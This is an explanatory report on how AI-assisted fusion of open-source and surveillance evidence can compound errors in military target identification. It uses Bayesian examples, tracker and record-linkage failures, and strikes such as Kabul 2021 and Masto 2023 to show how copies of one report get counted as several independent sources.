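# How errors compound when AI combines open-source evidence to identify military targets

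## How public evidence becomes a target, and the probability needed to follow it

Military target identification means judging whether a particular person, vehicle or building is something an armed force may attack. Analysts do this by combining several pieces of evidence into one judgement about an object, a process called fusion. The evidence can be secret, such as drone video and intercepted calls, or open-source, meaning anyone can obtain it, such as social media posts, videos, maps, news reports and commercial satellite images. Over the past decade, the United States and other countries have handed part of fusion to software that uses artificial intelligence (AI).

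Fusion can turn several weak pieces of evidence into a strong but false conclusion. A blurred photograph of crates, a post that mentions an armed group and an old database entry would each leave a careful analyst unsure. Together they amount to confirmation if all three concern the same building, come from people who observed it separately, and are still true. If the photograph shows the house next door, or the post repeats what someone else wrote, combining them gives the analyst more confidence than the evidence can support. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes military targeting software as a series of algorithms "chained together, each with their own pitfalls", whose flaws feed into one another. How badly the flaws compound depends on numbers that her description does not include.

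### From collection to approval

Armed forces divide the path from observation to attack in different ways, but it has roughly five steps. Collection gathers the raw material. Matching links each item to one object, as when an analyst or a program decides that a video shows a particular compound and not a similar one two streets away. Fusion combines the matched items into a judgement about what the object is. That judgement then goes into a target file, the record people use to review and approve a proposed target. Finally, reviewers assess the target and a commander decides whether to attack it. Early mistakes are hard for reviewers to catch because they work largely from the file, where a video of the wrong building looks much the same as a video of the right one.

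The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a statement of US targeting doctrine, sets out a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the result. Matching and fusion belong mostly to target development. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, which staff already know about and schedule for attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours, and leaves less time for checking. A military lawyer advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. A separate Joint Chiefs instruction covers the structure of the target file (an "electronic target folder" in US usage) and the vetting and validation of targets.

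NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* is more explicit about how a suspected entity becomes a target. Basic target development records the entity's identification, location, function, significance and description. These five items do not include a probability that the identification is correct. Intermediate development adds enough intelligence for the entity to qualify for validation, and advanced development adds what planners need to attack it. The entity stays on a candidate list until it is validated, after which it can move to the joint target list or a restricted list. Even then, calling it a target does not mean that attacking it would be lawful, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

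Fixed sites can stay on such lists for a long time. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article about the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, relies largely on unnamed former officials to describe the usual practice. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On this account, software compares new satellite images with old ones only if a reviewer notices an anomaly and asks for the comparison.

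### What the Maven Smart System does

Much of this work in the US military now runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir built. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Maven is a decision-support system, which processes data to help people decide, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) argues that armed forces have used AI mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous weapons.

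*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven in detail, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The system gathers many data feeds onto one map. Aalok Mehta, director of CSIS's AI centre, told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is "essentially an overlay". Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and each appears on screen in a yellow box. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question documents in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

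According to CSIS, people remain responsible for checking the labels. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, likewise said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The amount of human work surrounding that decision can vary. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, drawing on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026, reports that parts of the underlying platform can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system links sensor to weapon.

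The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. NATO's version reached full operational capability in June 2026, according to Janes.

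These figures measure volume, and CSIS adds one for efficiency. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS also judges that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rate, which makes the claim hard to assess. If 1% of 13,000 identifications were false (a rate chosen only for illustration), 130 places or people would be attacked by mistake.

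### How much is known about the open-source inputs

Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. There is no public list of the data sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Stanley has named radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs.

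Maven includes open-source material. Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024) listed social media posts "on unfolding crises or misinformation" among the data that planners could call up. In September 2026 a much larger public feed was about to go live inside NATO's Maven. It comes from Dataminr, whose software scans the internet, ship and aircraft transponders, images, video and sound in 150 languages. Breaking Defense's *Dataminr AI tech to go live on NATO Maven system* (2026) rests mostly on an interview with the company's chief executive, Ted Bailey. He also described a new five-year, $318 million Pentagon contract covering up to three million users, and said the platform would eventually fuse public information with data from military sensors.

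Planners may see a public post without using it as evidence against a particular building. The Pentagon listed situational awareness, protecting its own forces and warning of events as uses for the Dataminr contract, but did not list identifying targets. The NATO feed, however, is also meant for corroboration, where it matters most whether two items are independent. It is unclear from any of these accounts how much weight a public post carries in identifying a target, or whether the target file records where the post came from.

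Other systems are similar. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palantir's MetaConstellation can take in satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. The paper relies partly on the company's own description and warns that secrecy makes some guesswork unavoidable. Vision of Humanity summarises reports of two Israeli systems, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. According to those reports, the systems' output went to an analyst and then to a more senior intelligence officer for confirmation.

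The Pentagon has lately disclosed less about Maven's management. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm who directs the programme. The website of the Pentagon's AI office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, also no longer listed staff below the top two. Bloomberg (2026) described a March 2026 Pentagon memo arguing that making Maven a formal programme would allow rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. That suggests neither was fully in place when the war in Iran began, though outsiders cannot check this.

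It can also take years for the use of AI in a strike to become public. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. He said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Few people knew at the time that Maven was involved. The reported detection came from military surveillance, so the case is not evidence about open-source material.

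### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior probability

Because so little has been disclosed, an invented case shows most clearly how the errors work. Suppose analysts suspect that a walled compound is a weapons store. Before looking at any evidence about this compound, they need to know how common weapons stores are among the compounds they examine. Say there is one store for every 20 compounds that are something else. The prior odds are then 1 to 20, which is a probability of 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. This share of true targets among everything examined is called the base rate.

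Now a report arrives: a social media post claiming that men unload weapons there at night. Its value depends on two probabilities. Say that such a post would appear about 40% of real weapons stores, and about 10% of other compounds, because neighbours misread deliveries or settle scores. Dividing the first by the second gives 4. This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule then gives the updated, or posterior, odds:

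posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/20 × 4 = 1/5

Odds of 1 to 5 mean one chance in six, so the posterior probability is about 17%. The same result comes from counting. Take 2,100 compounds with this base rate:

| | Weapons store | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report exists | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| No report | 60 | 1,800 | 1,860 |
| Total | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

Of the 240 compounds with a report, 40 are weapons stores. The other 200 are ordinary compounds, which are so numerous that mistaken posts about 10% of them outnumber the reports of real stores. An analyst who forgot the base rate might read a likelihood ratio of 4 as odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the compound is a store. That would be correct only if the probability had been 50% before the post appeared.

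The absence of a report is also evidence, though weak here. Of the 1,860 compounds without a report, 60 are stores, so having no report lowers the probability that a compound is a store from 4.8% to 3.2%.

The starting odds depend on how the compound was found. If software had picked it out while scanning a whole province, where perhaps one compound in a thousand is a store, the same post would raise the probability only to about 0.4%. When a system examines more objects, a larger share of them are usually harmless, so each report has to be much stronger to justify the same conclusion.

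Each further report multiplies the odds again. A second report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring the compound to 44%, a third to 76% and a fourth to 93%. Together, four reports that would each persuade no one alone would make a strong case. The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that, given what the compound really is, one report's existence makes another no more likely. The ratio of 4 is also much less certain than it looks. It is likely to be a judgement, because measuring it would require counting how often such posts appear about compounds of both kinds and later finding out what each compound was, which is seldom possible in a war.

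### Accuracy, precision, calibration and origin

Suppose a program flags all 240 compounds with a report as weapons stores and clears the rest.

Accuracy is the share of all the program's judgements that are correct. Here that is 1,840 of 2,100, or about 88%, mostly because the program correctly does not flag 1,800 ordinary compounds.

Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are military targets. Here it is 40 of 240, or about 17%. The other 200 are false identifications, meaning objects wrongly judged to be military targets.

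A program is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. About 17% of the flagged compounds are stores, so the program would be well calibrated if it assigned each one a 17% probability of being a store.

If it put 80% on each claim, it would be overconfident, because fewer than 80% of the claims would prove true. Its accuracy and precision would not change. The 88% figure would be correct but nearly useless to a commander deciding about one flagged compound. A weapon's precision, in the everyday sense of landing where someone aimed it, doesn't help either if someone aimed it at the wrong building.

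Analysts can count either reports or origins. A report is a single item stating a claim, whoever first made it. An origin is the first observation from which one or more reports descend. If a neighbour films crates going into the compound and posts the video, two other accounts repost it and a news site writes it up, the analysts have four reports and one origin. Unless the target file includes each report's provenance, the recorded chain back to its origin, a reviewer cannot tell whether four people saw the crates or one did.

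## Matching an observation to the wrong person, vehicle or building

Misassociation means attaching a piece of evidence to the wrong person, vehicle, building or record. It can happen even when the evidence is excellent. For example, a sharp, genuine and recent video of men unloading rockets might be matched to the wrong compound.

Misclassification and location error can put the same false claim into a target file as misassociation. Misclassification is a wrong label on the right object, as when a video does show the compound in question but an analyst mistakes crates of tiles for crates of rockets. Location error is a wrong position, as when an analyst has the right building in mind but the coordinates point 60 metres east of it. A better image-recognition model would reduce misclassification, but it would not stop an analyst from matching the compound to a video filmed two streets away.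 Location error often turns into misassociation, because the next person to use the coordinates finds a building there and attaches the evidence to it.

### How trackers assign detections

A tracker is software that turns repeated detections into a path, or track, for each moving object. Each scan by a radar or drone camera produces new detections but doesn't identify which object caused each one. The tracker predicts where each object should be and then matches the new detections to tracks.

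A tracker first sets a gate, an area around the object's predicted position, and excludes detections outside it as too implausible. Trackers usually measure distance from the predicted position in multiples of the typical position error. Suppose a tracker predicts that a white car will be 100 metres along a street, with a typical error of 5 metres, and detects white cars at 104 and 112 metres. They are 0.8 and 2.4 times the typical error away, so both fall inside a gate set at three times the error.

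A nearest-neighbour tracker takes the car at 104 metres and ignores the other. When several cars are being tracked, a global version chooses the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. Joint probabilistic data association instead gives each detection a probability, here about 93% and 7% if one of the two must be the right car, and moves the track to the weighted average, 104.6 metres. The method is "joint" because it calculates the probabilities for all tracks together, so that one detection cannot be fully assigned to two tracks. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both possibilities and uses later scans to choose between them. With two options per scan, ten ambiguous scans leave 1,024 possible histories, so the software has to discard most of them early.

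None of these methods can recover information that the detections lack. *Track-To-Track Association for Fusion of Dimension-Reduced Estimates* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two stations follow the same two objects, and one sends compressed tracks to the other, which has to pair them with its own. In one random draw of noise, the correct pairing has a total squared distance of 0.10 and the swapped pairing 1.32. In a second draw, with the same objects and noise level, the correct pairing scores 0.22 and the swapped one 0.02, so the station would choose the wrong pairing and its score would look excellent. Chance matters less when the objects are further apart. In another example, the compression that gives the most accurate combined positions also makes the swapped pairing look perfect.

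A swap gives one object's history to another. Suppose a car that has just left a weapons store and a similar car delivering bread pass under a bridge together, and the tracker confuses them. The track that began at the weapons store now follows the delivery car. Later detections all fit that track well because they come from one car moving smoothly. Watching for longer adds detail about the delivery car without exposing the mistake, while the car from the weapons store is labelled harmless. To notice the swap, someone would need a feature such as a number plate or a dent, which belongs to the car itself rather than its position.

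Ickowicz and Le Cadre (2013), in *On the Effect of Data Contamination on Track Purity*, calculated how close a false measurement must be to do harm. Track purity is the probability that the share of false measurements in a track stays below a chosen level. They modelled an object moving in a straight line at constant speed, placed false measurements near its path, and asked how often the true measurements would fit the path better. For a long track and one false measurement, their result is approximately

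probability of correct association = 1 − e^(−λ²/2)

where λ is the false measurement's distance from the object's true position, in units of noise. This works out at 39% for a distance of one unit, 86% for two and 99% for three. The object's speed and direction make no difference.

A single false measurement three units away is therefore almost harmless, but several in a row are harmful. In the simulations, eight false measurements at 3.5 units did as much damage as two at 2.5 units or one at 1.8. An analyst should expect such runs in a city, where a similar car may drive beside the target for several scans.

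A false measurement can also cause further errors by pulling the estimated path towards the wrong object, which can make the next false match more likely than the true one. If errors were independent and occurred in 5% of scans, two in a row would occur about once every 400 scans. Ickowicz and Le Cadre regard independence as realistic only while errors are rare and runs are short. In their model, the target never turns and each scan has at most one false measurement, so the model shows how the danger grows but doesn't estimate how often military trackers fail.

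### How databases link records

People and buildings need matching across databases as well as video frames. Record linkage means deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing when they share no reliable identification number. The standard method, named after the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, dates from 1969. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reviews it and its successors.

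The program compares two records field by field. For each field it uses two probabilities: *m*, the chance that the field agrees if the records describe the same person, and *u*, the chance that it agrees if they describe different people. The ratio *m/u* is a likelihood ratio, like the 4 for the social media post about the compound. Its logarithm is the match weight, which lets the program add the weights for the fields instead of multiplying their ratios.

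Suppose a target file names a man, and an analyst finds a record with the same name, year of birth and town. Take *m* as 0.9 for the name, 0.9 for the year and 0.8 for the town. Take *u* as 0.02 for the year and 0.2 for the town. For the name, *u* depends on how common it is: say 0.02 for a common name and 0.001 for a rare one. The combined likelihood ratio is then 8,100 for the common name and 162,000 for the rare one. If exactly one record in the database is his, the probability that the analyst has found it is:

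| | Database of 10,000 people | Database of 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Common name | 45% | 0.8% |
| Rare name | 94% | 14% |

In the larger database, a record that agrees on all three fields is more likely to belong to a stranger than to the person being sought, even when the name is rare. The three fields agree in every cell of the table, so each record looks like a match.

The Fellegi–Sunter model sets two thresholds for linking pairs of records. The program links pairs that score above the upper threshold, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and marks the rest as possible links, traditionally for a clerk to check. The user chooses how many false links and missed links to tolerate, and the model minimizes the number of possible links within those limits.

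That guarantee depends on knowing *m* and *u*. The usual ways of estimating them assume that, given whether two records match, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another. This is often false. For example, brothers share a surname and often a town, so a program that counts both as separate evidence will score two brothers' records too highly as a match.

Linking records can work very well when the records are good. Binette and Steorts describe a 1959 project that linked 34,138 births in British Columbia to a file of 114,471 marriages. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Those records gave the names and birthplaces of both spouses. Wartime records are usually poorer. A United Nations commission collected testimony about killings in El Salvador years after many of them happened. Its files include three records of a José Flores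 killed in the same municipality in 1981, dated January, February and March. Another pair of records could describe one man or a father and son. In such cases an analyst can give only a probability that the records match, and that probability should carry forward into the final judgement about the target.

### How one bad link merges strangers

Programs seldom compare every pair of records, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records. They compare likely pairs and infer the rest: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, show how this goes wrong. The authors, engineers at the retailer Walmart, use three restaurant records:

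| Record | Name | Phone | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sakura Sushi | Portland number | 42 Oak St, Portland |
| 2 | Sakura Sushi | missing | missing |
| 3 | Sakura Sushi | Seattle number | 8 Elm Ave, Seattle |

The program gives records 1 and 2 a matching score of 0.91, and records 2 and 3 a score of 0.88. It never compares records 1 and 3. Chaining the two links merges a restaurant in Portland with one in Seattle, although their phone numbers and addresses conflict. Record 2 belongs to the Portland restaurant, so its link to the Seattle one is false. The paper's table marks that link as correct, which is an understandable mistake because neither pair looks wrong.

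The sparse record causes the false match because it has only a name, and so no details that could conflict with those of another Sakura Sushi. A target database could contain records like this, such as a message that gives only a surname or a post that mentions "the old warehouse". If one of them links a militant's record to a civilian's, chaining gives each man the other's whole history of addresses, contacts and movements at once, as a swapped track would.

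The remedy is a two-stage process called verified merging. First, each record joins only its best match, with no chaining. If a link then connects two groups, the program picks up to three typical records from each and compares them all directly. One clear conflict, or one score below the threshold, stops the merge. In the example, records 1 and 3 list different phone numbers, so comparing them directly would keep the restaurants apart.

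Pavani and colleagues tested this on six public datasets of between 864 and 5 million records. Their main score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of merged pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs found. All three approaches scored 1 on the smallest dataset. On the others the results varied widely:

| Dataset | No chaining | Chaining | Verified merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
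| Geographic settlements | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (publications) | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (music) | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining matches together greatly improved the results on the Cora dataset, where the underlying comparisons were very accurate. It ruined the results on the two largest datasets by joining unrelated records into huge clusters.

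Verified merging requires up to nine extra comparisons for each pair of groups. If a chain joins five groups, the program has to check all ten pairs, which takes up to 90 comparisons. At the paper's price of $12 per million comparisons, that is about a tenth of a cent. Missed links can matter more than this expense. On Cora, verified merging was more precise than chaining but had a slightly lower overall score. On MusicBrainz, it was worse than leaving the groups unmerged. The paper attributes this to the low precision of the comparisons there, about 0.51. That cannot be the full explanation, because verified merging did no harm on two other datasets with precision of 0.50 and 0.41.

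A direct check works only if both records contain details that could conflict. In targeting, getting those details would take the most effort, because someone may have to go out and collect them.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul shows that surveillance can accurately track the wrong person, though the published findings do not attribute the mistake to AI. Three days after an Islamic State bombing at the city's airport, a missile hit a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, including up to seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US charity. On 17 September 2021, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), gave an hour-by-hour account of the strike, transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021).

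In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. One recurring report was that the attackers would use a white Corolla. CENTCOM also had intelligence that Islamic State planners were using a particular compound, and it watched the compound with up to six drones. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car for eight hours, until the strike at 4:53 p.m.

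A reporter asked whether the operators had confused two cars during the day. McKenzie said that they had chosen this car because it visited the compound and had kept track of it from then on, so by his account there was no track swap. Analysts had wrongly matched intelligence about an attacker to an aid worker's car at the start.

Two matches supported that step, the type of car and the place. The type of car was weak evidence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan. Suppose the attackers were certain to use a white Corolla and one in ten innocent drivers also had one. The likelihood ratio would be 10, so seeing a white Corolla would raise the probability that its driver was an attacker from, say, 0.1% to only about 1%.

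The second match is disputed. McKenzie said that the compound was "very definitely associated" with the Islamic State and that militants fired rockets from it the next day. Just Security says the building was misidentified, citing later reporting that the military still did not know the true location. If that is right, analysts had linked intelligence about one building to a different building before Ahmadi arrived.

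At about 11:20 a.m., as Ahmadi and two passengers were unloading bags and jugs, US forces received intelligence that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. In the public account, the only link between that report and this car is the timing. Coincidences like this are easy to find over a long day. If 20 reports arrive while drones follow a car, and each has a 5% chance of fitting something the driver is doing, the chance that at least one fits is 64%.

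Most of the errors that followed were misclassifications. The targeting team mistook water containers for explosives, according to Just Security. The Pentagon partially released the military's own investigation after a freedom-of-information request. According to Airwars (2023), a group that records civilian harm, an official told investigators that the "careful" and "gingerly" way the men loaded the car had contributed to the decision. Investigators also noted that trees and an overhang limited the view of the courtyard. A large fireball after the strike seemed to confirm that the car held explosives, but analysts later concluded that a propane tank was the most likely cause.

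The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike separately. His full report is classified, but The Intercept (2021) quotes a one-page summary that gave "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" as causes. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he also cited the heightened threat and found no criminal negligence. Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* quotes Said's defense of the reasoning behind the strike: "It was not unreasonable. It just turned out to be incorrect".

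Confirmation bias explains why the team read jugs of water as explosives once it suspected Ahmadi, but it explains less well why the team first suspected him. It is also unclear whether the intelligence about a white Corolla was true of some other car. When a reporter asked, McKenzie said only that it was wrong about this one. If no attacker had a white Corolla, the intelligence was already false before anyone linked it to Ahmadi.

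The remedy for chained records suggests that the team should have compared the driver directly with the person the intelligence described. At 9:35 a.m. the Corolla stopped at a compound that, McKenzie said, "we now know" included an office of the charity. If the team had learned this during the day, it could have weighed a fact about the driver himself against a common type of car, a disputed address and a coincidence of timing. McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but he also said the imminent threat left no time to study the target's habits at length.

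### The Masto strike of 3 May 2023

The US military was looking for a particular man in Syria and killed another. At 11:42 a.m. on 3 May 2023, a US drone strike in the north-west of the country killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and some of his sheep. CENTCOM announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, publicly named Masto as a civilian victim 87 minutes after the strike, according to a timeline from Senator Warren's office. Local sources disputed the American account that day, and Airwars found only one outlet reporting that the leader of a terrorist group had died.

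More than a month later, an unnamed US official told CNN that the military was "no longer confident" it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. CENTCOM published its *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024) on 2 May 2024. A brigadier general and a team of ten had interviewed more than 40 witnesses and concluded that US forces "misidentified the intended Al Qaeda target" and killed Masto instead. The investigators found that the strike complied with the law of armed conflict and with military policy, but they also found "several issues that could be improved". The public summary does not list these issues because many of the facts are classified.

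Masto's death is a clearer example of misassociation than the Kabul strike, because CENTCOM was targeting a specific person and has admitted that it mistook Masto for him. The cause is much less clear, since a swapped track, a wrong address, a mistaken face or a bad link between two records could each have led to his death. The summary does not mention AI or open-source evidence, so the case is not evidence that either contributed.

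### How often misidentification appears in US records

Two strikes are too few to show how common the problem is. The best public evidence comes from more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained them through a lawsuit and analysed them with the law professor Oona Hathaway. The military judged just over 200 of the allegations credible, meaning it thought civilian casualties had more likely than not occurred.

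*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites a *New York Times* analysis that found misidentification in only 4% of the credible cases (eight or nine incidents), but found it was a major factor at 17% of the casualty sites the newspaper's reporters visited. In a separate and larger category, about a fifth of the cases in the military's documents, the military identified the target correctly but failed to notice civilians nearby.

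The gap between 4% and 17% suggests that the military's files understate misidentification, but not by how much, because reporters could not visit a random sample of sites. Neither figure is an error rate for strikes in general, because the assessments cover only alleged civilian harm. They leave out strikes that killed the intended people and mistakes that nobody reported. Hathaway and Khan also found that the military had sometimes dismissed allegations that later proved true.

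Most of the examples in their article are misclassifications. In September 2015 a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians. The military had taken the site for an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside opened and closed a gate for arriving vehicles. Nobody had seen weapons, but according to the file, the group tended to hide them. By that reasoning, the absence of weapons could never count as evidence that the site was civilian. In a strike north of Raqqa, a task force took white bags in a walled compound for ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of explosives. A later review concluded that the site was more likely a cotton gin. In both cases the missiles hit the buildings the analysts had been watching, but the analysts had misidentified what those buildings were.

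Hathaway and Khan define misidentification as mistaking civilians for combatants, which includes both wrong labels and wrong matches. Their figures therefore cannot show how many people died because analysts matched sound evidence to the wrong person or place.

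## Counting copies of one report as separate sources

Even when every report is about the right building, analysts can go wrong by counting the same information more than once. Suppose five social media posts describe men unloading weapons at the walled compound at night. The posts are strong evidence if five neighbours each saw the unloading, but if four of the posts repeat the fifth, all five should count as one report.

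Copying is only one way that reports can be dependent, meaning not independent:

| Kind of dependence | Example | What the extra report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Another account reposts the neighbour's video | Nothing |
| Rewrite | A news site retells the post in its own words | Nothing, unless the writer checked something |
| Shared origin | Two journalists interview the same neighbour | A check on the first journalist, but not on the neighbour |
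| Shared method | Two analysts apply the same rule of thumb to satellite images | A check on careless reading, but not on the rule |
| Coordinated falsehood | Two people with a grudge agree to post the same accusation | Nothing |

A shared origin is harder to spot than a copy, because the reports can differ in wording, length and detail. If the neighbour mistook crates of tiles for crates of rockets, both journalists will repeat the mistake in articles that look nothing alike. A shared method can produce the same mistake even from separate observations. Two analysts who have learned that ventilation shafts indicate a tunnel will both mistake a bakery for a tunnel site, even from different photographs. AI models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same texts were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges.

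Coordinated false posts do more damage than copied ones. A copy adds no evidence, but the original post still has a likelihood ratio of 4. If people with a grudge would post the accusation whatever the compound contained, their posts are equally likely whether it is a bakery or a weapons store. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that the compound is a weapons store stays at 4.8% however many accounts post the accusation.

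The United States counted one man's story many times before it invaded Iraq in 2003. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. US defence intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his interviews. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that several sources had described the laboratories. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that almost all the intelligence on the laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he was a fabricator. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story. The case involved secret interviews rather than open-source evidence or AI, but the error of counting one source as several is the same.

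### How many independent reports a set is worth

The effective number of reports is how many independent reports a set of dependent ones is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources together provide the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. If *k* reports have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, then

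effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical.

The formula comes from averaging. Suppose five people estimate the width of the compound, each with a typical error of 10 metres. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of only 4.5 metres. Shared errors do not cancel. The variance of the average (the square of its typical error) equals one person's variance multiplied by [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. With a correlation of 0.8, the average of the five estimates has a typical error of 9.2 metres, about the same as the average of 1.2 independent estimates would have.

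For the compound, an analyst can raise the likelihood ratio of one post to the power of the effective number of posts. Five independent posts have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, which turns prior odds of 1 to 20 into a probability of 98%. Five copies of one post have a combined ratio of only 4, which gives 17%. Five posts with a correlation of 0.8 have an effective number of 1.19, so their combined ratio is 4 to the power of 1.19, or 5.2, which gives 21%.

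| Correlation | Effective number of five posts | Probability with five posts | Probability with unlimited posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% | approaches 100% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 70% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 34% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 21% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% | 17% |

The values in the last column have a limit because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for panels of experts. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand more posts could not raise the probability above 22%. With only a few posts, even a weak correlation of 0.2 cuts the probability from 98% to 70%.

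If analysts treat five copies of one report as independent sources, they will expect about two of every 100 such compounds to be harmless, but about 83 will be.

The formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is only approximate for posts that make a yes-or-no claim, so the middle rows of the table are approximations. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for one kind of yes-or-no report. Three agreeing reports from one source were equivalent to 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, where the formula gives 1.88, and to 1.27 at a correlation of 0.6, where it gives 1.36. The 21% for the compound may therefore be slightly too high.

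The correlation alone does not determine the probability that the compound is a store either. Suppose that in 80% of cases all five accounts repeat a single observer, and in the other 20% each account observes the compound separately. The correlation between any two accounts is again 0.8. But five separate observers would all post about only 1% of real stores, and about one ordinary compound in 100,000. Five matching posts are therefore almost certainly copies, and the probability that the compound is a store is about 17%, not 21%. To choose between these figures, an analyst would have to know how the posts came about, and without a provenance record the analyst lacks that information.

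### Covariance intersection

Engineers who track vehicles have a method for combining estimates when they do not know how correlated the estimates are. They need it because stations that exchange estimates may receive their own information back from a neighbour.

Suppose two stations independently locate a vehicle, each with a typical error of 10 metres. They swap estimates and each takes the average, which correctly reduces the typical error to 7.1 metres. Both stations now hold the same estimate. If they swap again and treat the estimate they receive as new evidence, each will calculate a typical error of 5 metres. After five swaps in total, each will calculate 1.8 metres. The actual typical error is still 7.1 metres, because neither station has observed the vehicle again.

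*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates a car and a truck that track a white van towards a junction and keep exchanging estimates. When the car's software ignored the information the two estimates had in common, it tracked the van fairly well at first. Then it underestimated its own error so much that it gave too little weight to new measurements and overshot the van's left turn. Inflated confidence in a target file could cause the same problem, since reviewers who start out 98% confident need far more contrary evidence to change their minds than reviewers who start out 17% confident.

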